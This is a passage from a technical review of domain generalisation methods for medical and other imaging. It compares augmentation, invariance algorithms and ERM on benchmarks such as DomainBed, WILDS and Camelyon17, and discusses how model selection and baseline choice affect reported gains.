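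Stain augmentation without normalisation also ranked first over all nine external test sets. Normalisation without any colour augmentation did worse than converting the images to greyscale and randomly varying their brightness and contrast. Tellez and colleagues conclude that developers should always use colour augmentation and can treat normalisation as optional. Normalising a large slide also takes between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours, whereas augmentation adds no work once the network is in use. Augmentation lowered performance on the Dutch hospital's own test slides by less than 1% on average.

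### Which differences should a developer randomise?

Randomising everything that differs between domains may destroy useful information. In camera-trap photographs, for example, the exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is specific to the camera and does not help a model recognise the species elsewhere. But the background also shows whether the camera is in a savanna or a rainforest, which is useful because an elephant is much more likely to appear in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest.

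In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label across all domains.

| | Similar in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps to predict the label** | Keep: the animal itself, the shape of tumour cells | Keep: habitat, tissue features linked to cancer stage |
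| **Does not help** | Randomising is optional: the direction an animal faces | Randomise: individual trees, stain colour |

"Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations" calls an augmentation targeted if it randomises only the features that vary between domains but are unrelated to the label. For tissue slides, the paper uses stain augmentation. For camera traps, its augmentation pastes each animal onto a background from a camera that has also photographed that species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.

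The table compares these targeted augmentations with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard image alterations, and with two of the invariance methods. All scores were measured on new domains.

| Method | Tumour patches, fifth hospital (accuracy, %) | Animals, new cameras (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| CORAL | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| IRM | 62.4 | 27.8 |
| RandAugment | 75.3 | 33.3 |
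| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.5 |

The 25-point gain at the fifth hospital is much larger than any gain from changing the training objective. Accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals also rose, from 89.3% to 96.7%.

The size of the gain depends partly on the baseline. Koh and colleagues measured 70.3% for ordinary training on the same task, which would make the gain 20 points. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions, stain augmentation added only 1.1 points, because accuracy was already 96.0%. They also used labelled slides from the fourth hospital to choose settings, as the WILDS benchmark allows. Perhaps more importantly, researchers already knew that these hospitals differ mainly in their stains, while a laboratory preparing for an unknown hospital may guess the wrong difference.

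To test whether preserving habitat mattered, they also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera. Macro F1 was 34.7, compared with 36.5 when the cameras had to share a species. In a similar test on birdsong from new microphones, macro F1 was 27.8 without augmentation, 33.7 when calls were pasted onto recordings from any region, and 37.8 when the recordings had to come from the same region. Most of the benefit came from changing the background at all, but keeping the habitat added a useful amount.

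#### Why randomising features reduces the need for more hospitals

Gao and colleagues explain the results with a linear model in which p features vary between domains but only a few of them matter for the label. Let C be the extra risk, compared with the best possible model, of ignoring all p features. If the number of training domains D is smaller than p, ordinary training has an expected extra risk of at least

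C × (1 − D/p)

The simulations use 505 features (p = 505), of which only five matter. With three training domains, the bound is 99.4% of C, so the model gains almost nothing from the five useful features. Each domain supplies only one example of how the 505 features occur together, and three examples leave many accidental correlations. More images from the same domains don't help, because the bound holds even with unlimited images.

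Targeted augmentation makes the 500 useless features unpredictive, so the model only has to learn about the other five. The model's extra risk then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, where D is the number of domains. Randomising all 505 features leaves an extra risk of exactly C, however many domains there are.

The guarantee for targeted augmentation is of limited use in medicine because, with five useful features, its conditions require more than 100 training domains. The simulations showed an advantage with far fewer domains, but they used the same simple linear model as the guarantee.

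### Random convolutions and synthetic scans

The same organ can be bright in a CT scan and dark in an MRI scan, or the reverse. To simulate such differences, RandConv passes each training image through a convolution with random weights, which replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours. Each new set of weights changes the image's texture and contrast but leaves the organs in the same places.

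A single random convolution can't reproduce every difference between CT and MRI. In one MRI image, the heart's two lower chambers have similar brightness and the muscle around them looks different. In the corresponding CT image, the right chamber resembles the muscle and the left one stands out. The convolution applies the same change across the whole image, so it tends to give similar regions similar new values and can't separate the chambers.

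*Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (Thaler, Urschler and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a different random convolutional network for each labelled structure. It blends the results near the borders, because sharp edges would reveal the correct outline. The technique needs an outline of every structure, which segmentation datasets already contain but most classification datasets do not.

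They also adjust each new scan before giving it to the network. If a point is brighter than 80% of the new scan, it receives the brightness that exceeds 80% of the points in a typical training scan. In symbols, a point with brightness v becomes

F_S⁻¹(F_T(v))

where F_T(v) is the share of the new scan no brighter than v, and F_S⁻¹ converts that share into a brightness from the training scans. This step uses the new scan itself but does not retrain the network.

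The usual measure of segmentation accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. A score of 100% means a perfect match. Thaler and colleagues trained a network on one kind of scan or on scans from one centre, tested it on another, and compared the result with that of a network trained on the target domain.

| Test | Trained on the target domain | Trained elsewhere with their method | Gap |
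|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, MRI to CT, four structures | 92.3 | 90.8 | 1.5 |
| Prostate MRI, other centres to centre C | 93.7 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
| Heart, MRI to cine MRI, relaxed heart | 91.0 | 79.6 | 11.4 |
| Heart, CT to cine MRI, contracted heart | 89.9 | 74.0 | 15.9 |

The gap of 1.5 points comes from only four test scans, so a better summary is the average gap of 2.8 points over 16 combinations of source and target covering the abdomen, heart and prostate. Centre C had the largest gap of the 16, but its test set contained only two scans. Thaler and colleagues suspect that different equipment and a very high rate of prostate cancer made this centre unusual.

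Cine MRI, which records the beating heart, was even harder. Its results are more reliable because they come from 157 patients. A network trained on CT with ordinary augmentation had a Dice score of 15.6 on the contracted heart, and the new method raised this to 74.0.

SynthSeg, a tool for segmenting brain scans, is trained entirely on synthetic images. To make each image, software distorts a label map, which records the brain structure at each point, then gives each structure a random brightness and adds noise and blur. Many of the images look unlike any real scan, but a network trained on them can't depend on the contrast of a particular scanner. However, a kind of lesion that is missing from the maps will also be missing from the training images.

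### Learning the differences from the training hospitals

Stain augmentation requires someone to identify the difference between hospitals and write a program that imitates it. In model-based domain generalisation (MBDG), Robey and colleagues instead train a network to imitate the differences between the training domains.

They assume that the hospitals differ only by a transformation G(x, e), which turns an underlying image x into the image that hospital e would produce. The label depends on x and not on the hospital. A predictor f is invariant to G if it gives the same prediction for every version of an image. Its risk is then the same at every hospital, so the worst-case problem no longer contains a maximum:

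minimise over f: R(f)
subject to: f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every image x and every domain e in E_all

Here R(f) is the risk on the underlying images. Unlike CORAL or DANN, MBDG compares the predictions for two versions of the same image, so it does not penalise a model just because hospitals have different mixes of patients.

Nobody knows the true G, so Robey and colleagues approximate it with MUNIT, an image-to-image network. MUNIT learns to separate an image into its content, such as the arrangement of cells, and a code for its style, such as its colours. It can then rebuild the image with a different style. Training it requires no labels and no images from the target hospital.

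Exact equality between predictions is too strict for a real network, so MBDG allows an average difference of up to a small margin m. Each training step works as follows:

1. MUNIT makes a copy of every image in a small batch, using a random style.
2. The program computes the classification loss L on the original images and the average difference d between the predictions for the originals and the copies.
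3. The classifier's parameters move in the direction that reduces L + βd.
4. The penalty weight β becomes max(0, β + η(d − m)), where η is a step size.

This is a primal-dual method, in which the primal step updates the classifier and the dual step updates the penalty weight β. β grows when the predictions differ by more than the margin m, which penalises the difference more heavily, and shrinks when they differ by less. The developer still has to choose m, but it is easier to interpret than a fixed penalty weight because it directly limits how much predictions may change.

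#### Does the method really gain 30 points?

Robey and colleagues claim improvements of up to 30 percentage points over the best earlier methods. The table gives their main accuracy figures. FMoW is the satellite land-use dataset in WILDS.

| Dataset | ERM | Best other method tested | MBDG | Data used to select models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 36.7% | 40.7% (DANN) | 68.5% | A held-out training domain |
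| Camelyon17 | 73.3% | 62.1% (ARM) | 94.8% | The fourth hospital |
| FMoW | 51.3% | 51.1% (IRM) | 52.3% | A separate OOD validation set |
| PACS | 83.0% | 83.7% (MTL) | 85.6% | A held-out training domain |

The claimed gain of 30 points comes from Colored MNIST, where MBDG beat DANN by 27.8 points. This dataset violates the method's assumption, because the relation between colour and label changes between domains. MBDG still worked because MUNIT learned to turn red digits green, and the constraint stopped the classifier from using colour. In the domain with the reversed colours, MBDG reached 63.5% accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues had already achieved 73.0% in a similar test by converting the digits to greyscale.

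The experiments on Colored MNIST show more clearly which parts of MBDG matter. Ordinary training on the images from MUNIT averaged 48.3%, and a version with a fixed penalty weight averaged 58.1%, compared with 68.5% for the full method. The constraint and the adjustable weight therefore both seem to help.

The Camelyon17 result is more relevant to medicine. MBDG beat ERM by 21.5 points, and its standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points, compared with 9.9 for ERM. Both methods used labelled slides from the fourth hospital to select models, so the comparison was fair in that respect. However, a laboratory without labelled slides from an additional hospital could not repeat it exactly.

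It is less clear whether the transformation had to be learned. Stain augmentation alone reached 90.5% in experiments by Gao and colleagues, only about four points less than MBDG, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differed. When Robey and colleagues replaced MUNIT inside MBDG with standard changes to colour and brightness, the method still did well, though MUNIT did best. All the MBDG figures come from the paper that introduced it. The stain results independently support making predictions insensitive to colour, but they do not test MBDG itself.

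The gains on the other two datasets were small. On PACS, MBDG beat ERM by 2.6 points on average because of a large gain on sketches (85.2% against 74.8%), but it did worse than ERM on paintings. Eastwood and colleagues later reported 85.5% for ERM on PACS, almost the same as MBDG's 85.6%, though they selected models differently. On FMoW, the gain was one point. Restyling a satellite image probably can't reproduce how land use changes over time.

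MUNIT also learns only from differences between the training domains. The theory requires invariance to every possible hospital, but a network trained on three hospitals' slides may never produce the stain of a fourth. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the learned transformations can't be expected to cover everything that might change in a new domain.

### Mixing images and disturbing their structure

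Mixup doesn't require knowing or learning how domains differ. It averages two training images i and j, and averages their labels in the same proportion:

new image = a·xᵢ + (1 − a)·xⱼ
new label = a·yᵢ + (1 − a)·yⱼ

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Mixup scored 69.4% at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, against 65.2% without augmentation. That difference could be due to chance. On the camera traps, Mixup did slightly worse than no augmentation, with a macro F1 of 28.9 against 30.2. Gao and colleagues suggest that mixing can distort useful features such as the shape of cells. A variant called LISA, which mixes images of the same class from different domains, reached 73.6% on the tumour patches but also failed to help on the camera traps.

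MixStyle mixes the average level and spread of a network's internal features, instead of the pixels, to combine the styles of two images while keeping the content of one. With a single source domain, it has few different styles to combine. For models trained on MRI and tested on CT, Thaler and colleagues list Dice scores on abdominal organs of 64.0 for MixStyle, 76.6 for RandConv and 87.6 for their own method. They took the first two scores from an earlier paper, so differences in preparing the scans may account for some of the gap.

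*PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) alters the structure of an image rather than its style. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly determine contrast and texture, while phases mostly determine where edges and shapes appear. PhaseAT keeps the amplitudes fixed and shifts the phases by a limited amount, choosing the shifts that most increase the classifier's loss. The classifier trains on the original and altered images.

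The gains on Camelyon17 varied widely with the training hospital. When Sharshar and colleagues trained on one hospital and tested on the other four, the average gain over ERM ranged from 3.0 points (55.6% to 58.6%) to 22.2 points (52.1% to 74.3%). When they trained on several hospitals, average accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.7%. They selected models using only data from the training hospitals, which is stricter than selecting them with data from a fourth hospital.

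It is unclear why PhaseAT works, because it leaves the amplitudes unchanged, and Sharshar and colleagues say that differences between scanners and sites mainly affect the amplitudes. It may help by making the classifier less dependent on fine details. Their main comparisons cover ERM and three recent methods but not stain augmentation, which would be the more useful test for a pathology laboratory.

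### Differences that are difficult to simulate

MBDG assumes that prevalence and labelling are the same in every domain. Recolouring can't correct for differences in them either, because it doesn't change the labels.

The abdominal scans provide a real example of a labelling problem. In one MRI dataset, the annotators included the renal pelvis, the funnel that collects urine, as part of the kidney, while annotators of the other datasets left it out. When Thaler and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and tested it on a large set of CT scans, it scored 9.5 points lower than a network trained on those scans. Training on a different MRI dataset reduced the gap to 2.7 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a network cannot learn from simulated changes in contrast which definition of a kidney the next hospital uses.

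Removing colour can also remove evidence of disease. Tellez and colleagues interpret the weaker results for greyscale images as a sign that colour carries useful information. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the mean AUC for greyscale images over the nine external test sets was only about 0.01 below that of the best stain augmentation. In photographs of skin, however, doctors use a mole's colours to judge whether it might be cancerous. Strong random recolouring of these photographs could make a harmless mole look suspicious while leaving its label unchanged.

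Molecules present a more basic problem. Changing the colour of a tissue image doesn't change whether it shows a tumour, but replacing one atom in a drug can stop it from binding to its target. Some changes are always safe, such as rotating a molecule in space or writing the same molecule as a different text string, but they only give the model another description of a known molecule, not an example with a new scaffold. To simulate a new scaffold, a chemist would need to know how replacing one ring with another affects the property, which is usually what the model is supposed to predict. Fan and colleagues had exact knowledge of this kind for molecular weight but not for solubility, where their method barely helped.

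## Do these algorithms beat ordinary training in fair comparisons?

Usually they don't. General-purpose algorithms such as CORAL, IRM and Group DRO rarely beat ordinary training (ERM) by more than a point on new domains when researchers use the same network, augmentation and tuning for both, and some do much worse. More specialised methods sometimes do better, including several in a 2026 benchmark of video, sound and vibration data. Some researchers also argue that the standard benchmarks can't show what these algorithms are good for.

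### Choosing settings without target data

A laboratory with slides from hospitals A, B and C might train its detector 20 times, with different settings each time, but without slides from hospital D it can't test which settings work best there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to choose.

| Selection method | How the laboratory picks a setting | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | It sets aside some slides from A, B and C and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all of them together | Slides from D resemble those from A, B and C |
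| Leave-one-domain-out | It trains on two hospitals and tests on the third, in all three combinations, then retrains on all three with the setting that had the best average | D comes from the same population of hospitals as A, B and C |
| Target-data oracle | It picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled slides from D | Labelled slides from D are available |

Leave-one-domain-out validation simulates the move to a new hospital. But each trial model is trained on only two hospitals, and the best setting for training on two may not be the best for training on three.

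Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to evaluate an algorithm, because it uses target data, which domain generalisation rules out. They include it to see how much better model selection could help. To limit its advantage, they check each setting against the target data only once, at the final checkpoint, for a total of 20 checks.

A new method can appear to beat ERM only because its models were selected using more information. On Camelyon17, identically trained ERM models had a standard deviation of 6.4 points in accuracy at the fifth hospital. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the best of 20 such runs will be about 12 points above the average. If a researcher uses labels from the target hospital to pick the best of 20 runs of a new method, but picks the baseline without them, they could therefore report a 12-point gain for a method that is no better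 than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that some researchers don't report how they chose their settings, so readers can't rule this out.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare algorithms under identical conditions. In the first version of their paper, from July 2020, they compare ERM with eight other algorithms on seven image datasets. Two datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain altered handwritten digits, and the other five contain photographs or drawings.

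They hid each domain of a dataset in turn and trained on the rest. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they tried 20 random settings. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets in that first version.

| Selection method | ERM | Best other algorithm | Worst other algorithm |
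|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% (Group DRO) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.1% (class-conditional DANN) |
| Target-data oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.2% (DANN) |

No algorithm beat ERM by as much as one point under any selection method. CORAL's 0.2-point lead under source validation varied by dataset. It was 1.1 points ahead on Office-Home (pictures of household objects) but 0.8 points behind on Terra Incognita (camera-trap photographs).

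ERM also beat the best scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They think ERM did better because they used a larger network than most earlier work (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), strong augmentation and careful tuning. They point out that this does not refute the earlier papers, since the competing methods might also improve with the same changes. But it means that some published gains came from comparing a well-tuned new method with a weak baseline.

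ERM averages 3.2 points lower with leave-one-domain-out selection than with source validation, and most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 69.5% with source validation.

Later work on the same benchmark gives similar results. Eastwood and colleagues reported an average of 63.3% for ERM on the five datasets without digits, compared with 63.8% in the first version of DomainBed.

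#### Colored MNIST and the verdict on IRM

IRM became known for its result on Colored MNIST, and that result depends almost entirely on the selection method. These scores come from the first version of the paper.

| Selection method | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target-data oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Colour usually agrees with the label in two of the three domains, and the relation is reversed in the third. If DomainBed holds out either of the first two domains for testing, colour has opposite relations to the label in the two training domains. A model trained on both gains little from colour and has to use shape, which is right 75% of the time. If DomainBed holds out the reversed domain, colour usually agrees with the label in both training domains, so the model learns to use colour and is right only about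 10% of the time on the held-out domain. These three accuracies average 53%, close to ERM's actual score.

Source validation can't improve on this because, with the reversed domain hidden, a network that uses colour scores about 85% on held-out source data, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75%. Even if one of the 20 IRM runs learns to ignore colour, source validation will pick a run that uses it instead. The oracle can pick the run that ignores colour, which is probably how IRM reaches 70.2%.

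Models chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation do worse than guessing. A likely reason is that one domain is hidden for testing and another is held out for validation, which leaves each trial model only one domain to learn from. The model learns to use whichever relation between colour and label holds in that domain, and fails if the held-out domain has the opposite relation. The settings with the best validation scores may then be those whose models learned the least.

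*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports the same pattern within Colored MNIST, with poor accuracy in the reversed domain and high accuracy in the other two. Adding a training domain in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time did not close the gap, but adding one with reversed colours brought the worst domain much closer to the others. This suggests that the choice of training domains can matter more than their number, since only a domain where the shortcut fails shows that it is unreliable.

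IRM's oracle result on Colored MNIST also raises its average over all seven datasets to 69.2%, slightly above ERM's 68.9%. On the other six, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ERM.

### WILDS

Cartoons and coloured digits are very different from hospital data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves suggest medical images as a better test. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on the more realistic shifts in WILDS. The table covers the five datasets in which every test domain is new.

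| Task | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches, new hospital | Accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Molecules, new scaffolds | Average precision (%) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Genetically altered cells, new laboratory batches | Accuracy (%) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Wheat heads, new fields | Accuracy (%) | 51.2 | not tested | not tested | 47.9 |

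A specialised algorithm beat ERM only once, when CORAL led by 1.8 points on the camera traps. ERM had the highest score on all four datasets that mix new domains with familiar groups, usually by a small margin.

The tumour results are noisy. Standard deviations across runs ranged from 6.4 to 8.1 points, so the 1.9-point difference between ERM and Group DRO is weak evidence of a real difference, and even IRM's 6.1-point deficit could be partly due to chance. Gao and colleagues later found ERM ahead of IRM and CORAL by smaller margins.

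The molecular results are much clearer, because no standard deviation was above 0.6 points. CORAL's average precision was a third lower than ERM's, and IRM's was more than 40% lower. The training scaffolds have fewer than eight molecules each on average, which is very little data for comparing features across scaffolds. Methods built for a few large domains may not suit thousands of tiny ones.

Koh and colleagues chose settings in a fourth way, using labelled data from domains outside both the training and test sets, such as the fourth hospital for the tumour detector. They found that this worked at least as well as validation on the training domains, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that validation on the training domains beat leave-one-domain-out. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement. Most WILDS datasets have many domains, so accuracy on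 a few held-out cameras is a reasonable guide to accuracy on other new cameras. DomainBed has few domains, and they are very different, so accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to accuracy on photographs.

These comparisons cover only a few algorithms, and Koh and colleagues note that CORAL and Group DRO were designed for other problems. Still, the results show that a laboratory with data from several hospitals can't assume an invariance penalty will help.

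### Why ERM scores differ between papers

A fair comparison needs a stable baseline, but ERM's score on the same dataset can vary by more than the gains many papers claim. Four papers cited in this report give an ERM accuracy for Camelyon17.

| Paper | ERM accuracy | Tested at |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 65.2% | Fifth hospital |
| Koh and colleagues | 70.3% | Fifth hospital |
| Robey and colleagues | 73.3% | Fifth hospital |
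| Sharshar and colleagues | 77.9% | Average over all five hospitals |

A new method that scored 72% at the fifth hospital would beat one paper's ERM result by almost seven points but fall short of another's. The highest figure in the table comes from a different test, in which Sharshar and colleagues held out each hospital in turn and ERM's accuracy ranged from 67.2% to 84.6% depending on the hospital. Sharshar and colleagues reported standard deviations of at most 1.7 points, well below the 6.4 that Koh and colleagues measured, so the training procedures probably differed as well.

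Selection methods can cause similar confusion. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists two ERM scores for Terra Incognita, 53.0% quoted from earlier work and 48.6% reproduced. The first version of DomainBed reports 52.7% for ERM on that dataset with oracle selection and 47.2% with source validation, so the quoted score may come from oracle selection and the reproduced one from a stricter method. A new algorithm that scored 51% would appear to beat ERM only if it were compared with the reproduced score.

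The random seed alone can change a model's score. In *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a baseline network's score on one outside group of patients ranged from 0.444 to 0.523 over ten seeds. On this task, a gain of 0.05 from a single run would therefore be very weak evidence that a method is better. The paper also used ten seeds to test its own two methods, which many papers do not do.

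### Averaging the weights of one network

One reply to DomainBed is that later methods have improved on ERM. A well-known example is *SWAD* (2021), which looks for flat minima, where the training loss stays low even if the network's parameters change slightly.

Flatness might help because a flatter loss curve rises less when the best parameter value changes. Suppose a network has one parameter θ, and its loss near the best value θ* is ½h(θ − θ*)², where h measures how steep the curve is. If the curve is shifted by δ at a new hospital, keeping θ* adds ½hδ² to the loss there. With δ = 0.1, the extra loss is 0.5 for a steep curve with h = 100 but only 0.005 for a flat one with h = 1.

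To find a flat region, SWAD builds on an older technique called stochastic weight averaging. *SelfReg* (2021) writes the average as

w_avg = (w_m + w_{m+c} + … + w_{m+kc}) / (k + 1)

where w_t is the full set of network weights after training step t. The average starts at step m and takes a new snapshot every c steps. Snapshots taken late in training tend to lie around the edge of a low region, so their average tends to lie nearer the middle. SWAD takes snapshots more often than the older technique does (the D stands for "densely").

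*SWAD* reports better results than ERM, and its weight averaging is useful to developers because it takes little extra computation. But the averaging formula doesn't refer to hospitals or any other domain, so it improves ordinary training too, and developers can add it to almost any algorithm. *SelfReg* tested averaging alongside its own method but left it out of its DomainBed comparison to keep the comparison fair. A method that uses averaging needs an ERM baseline that also uses it, or readers can't tell whether the gain came from averaging or from the rest of the method.

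### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Another reply is that ERM wins because the benchmarks favour it. This argument starts from a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy on the Line*. When they plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the source data, the points lay close to a rising line. The pattern held across network designs, settings, amounts of data and training times, and it appeared in two WILDS datasets, the satellite images and the camera traps.

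Where the pattern holds, a developer can improve accuracy on new domains by improving it on familiar ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the pattern also gives a reason to select models by their source accuracy. This would help explain why source validation works fairly well on DomainBed. But a developer still cannot use the pattern to tell how accurate the chosen model will be at a new hospital, because fitting the line requires labels from that hospital.

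Shortcuts should weaken the correlation between accuracy on source data and accuracy on unseen data, since they raise the first and lower the second. Salaudeen and three co-authors argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the correlation appears because, in many popular benchmarks, shortcuts don't change in a way that harms accuracy. On those benchmarks, a method that discards shortcuts loses useful information without improving accuracy on unseen data.

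In Colored MNIST, for example, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test domain, so the shape rule beats the colour rule by 65 points and an algorithm that removes colour looks useful. If colour agreed 85% of the time, the colour rule would win by 10 points, and the same algorithm would look harmful even though it removed colour equally well.

A related paper by Salaudeen and colleagues, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a theoretical condition for a useful test. The shortcut's correlation with the label has to reverse in the new domain, or become much weaker relative to the noise. The paper also shows that in benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy on the source data is not strongly and positively correlated with accuracy on new data.

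#### Failures hidden by the average

A benchmark may include harmful shortcuts even when plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data gives a clear line. Suppose two models check 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital for collapsed lungs. Of these X-rays, 800 are from patients who already have a chest drain and 200 are from untreated patients.

| Model | Treated patients | Untreated patients | All patients |
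|---|---|---|---|
| Relies less on drains | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Relies more on drains | 90% | 40% | 80% |

If the second model is also more accurate at the training hospitals, the overall scores follow the usual trend, in which models that do better at the training hospitals also do better at new ones. But the first model does better among untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for groups of examples on which higher in-distribution accuracy no longer goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy. It found such groups in several widely used benchmarks. A search through many examples can turn up a few such examples by chance, so the result is more convincing if the examples have something in common.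 Salaudeen and colleagues say that theirs form semantically coherent groups.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features (ones that do not help to predict the label) can make source accuracy and accuracy on new data negatively correlated. This is a plausible risk in medicine, where many labels come from software that sometimes misreads radiologists' reports.

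#### How far does this defend the algorithms?

The criticism seems right about datasets such as PACS, where nothing in the design makes a shortcut reverse between drawings and photographs. ERM's success there is weak evidence that it would cope with a hospital shortcut. Researchers still rely on these datasets. For example, in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) tested a new method on four DomainBed benchmarks and described its accuracy as competitive. The method looks for directions of variation that all the training domains share.

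The criticism explains ERM's other wins less well. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17, so that benchmark does not simply reward source accuracy, but CORAL, IRM and Group DRO still failed to beat ERM there. Colored MNIST contains the kind of reversal that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for. With source validation, the eight other algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on it, and none beat ERM.

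Even with a better benchmark, an algorithm that removes shortcuts needs a model selection method that does not bring them back. Selecting models on validation data from the training hospitals will bring back any shortcut that works at all of those hospitals. To avoid this, a laboratory would need to validate on data from a hospital where the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed, such as one where pneumonia is equally common on every ward. But it would have to know the shortcut in advance, and then it could often remove the shortcut by balancing or augmenting the data instead.

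### Comparisons from 2026

In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues tested ERM and eight specialised methods on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, then chose the best using validation data from the source domains.

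The table shows average accuracy on new domains for ERM and two of the specialised methods. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from several inputs, and MBCD keeps one input from dominating the others. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on data from the target domain.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
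| Actions in new kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new conditions, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in new datasets, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM and that none is best everywhere. The second point is well supported, because MBCD had the highest accuracy on the kitchen data but did worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment.

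The word "marginal" seems too pessimistic. There are ten average scores to compare, four for each of the two action datasets (one per combination of inputs) and one each for motor faults and sentiment. MOOSA beat ERM on all ten, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. CMRF and JAT also beat ERM on all ten, though the gains from JAT, which uses the same gradient reversal as DANN, were mostly smaller. The tables don't show how much the scores varied between seeds, and the comparisons share some data, so they are not ten independent tests. MOOSA and the benchmark also share three authors. Still, a consistent lead under source validation is better evidence for specialised methods than DomainBed or WILDS provided.

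Even so, most of the gap between ERM and the model trained on target data remains. MOOSA closed about 28% of it on motor faults and only 8% on the actions by humans, animals and cartoons.

More varied training data helped at least as much as a better algorithm. ERM trained on video and sound from one kitchen averaged 51.3% in the others. Training on two kitchens raised this to 59.8%, a gain of 8.5 points. Replacing ERM with the best algorithm, still with two training kitchens, added 5.1 points. The second kitchen also added examples, so variety may not explain the whole 8.5-point gain.

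#### Medical imaging

Medical imaging has no recent comparison of algorithms on the scale of DomainBed. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes U-Bench, a benchmark that tests 100 variants of one network design (the U-Net) on 28 datasets, eight of them reserved as unseen test data. Scores were near the maximum on familiar datasets but still differed between variants on the unseen ones. Because U-Bench compares network designs, it doesn't show whether a different training objective would help.

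*Medical Image Segmentation* also reports that the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a widely used collection of scans, may contain near-duplicate images. Near-duplicates that appear in both training and test data would make any algorithm look better than it is.

Smaller medical studies have begun to follow DomainBed's advice. Diaz and colleagues compared MaskGen with other methods on six datasets with five kinds of shift. They tuned the main setting of each competing method by grid search and used the same strong augmentation for all methods, including ERM. But the ERM baseline received only the scan, without MaskGen's pretrained features, so MaskGen's lead may come partly from those features rather than from its training method.

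On Camelyon17, the recent methods that Sharshar and colleagues tested averaged about 81–82% across the five hospitals, roughly three to four points above ERM but below PhaseAT. These gains, obtained with source validation, are larger than those on DomainBed.

In *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026) studied models trained on a single source and concluded that the best existing methods are far from good enough for use with patients.

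Their motivating case was a network for detecting blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs) recorded during exercise. They trained it on 1,000 patients from 2010 and tested it on 200 other patients from that year and 92 from 2025. Between the 2010 and 2025 test groups, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 79.0% to 46.0%, and the share of negative predictions that were correct fell from 81.8% to 49.0%.

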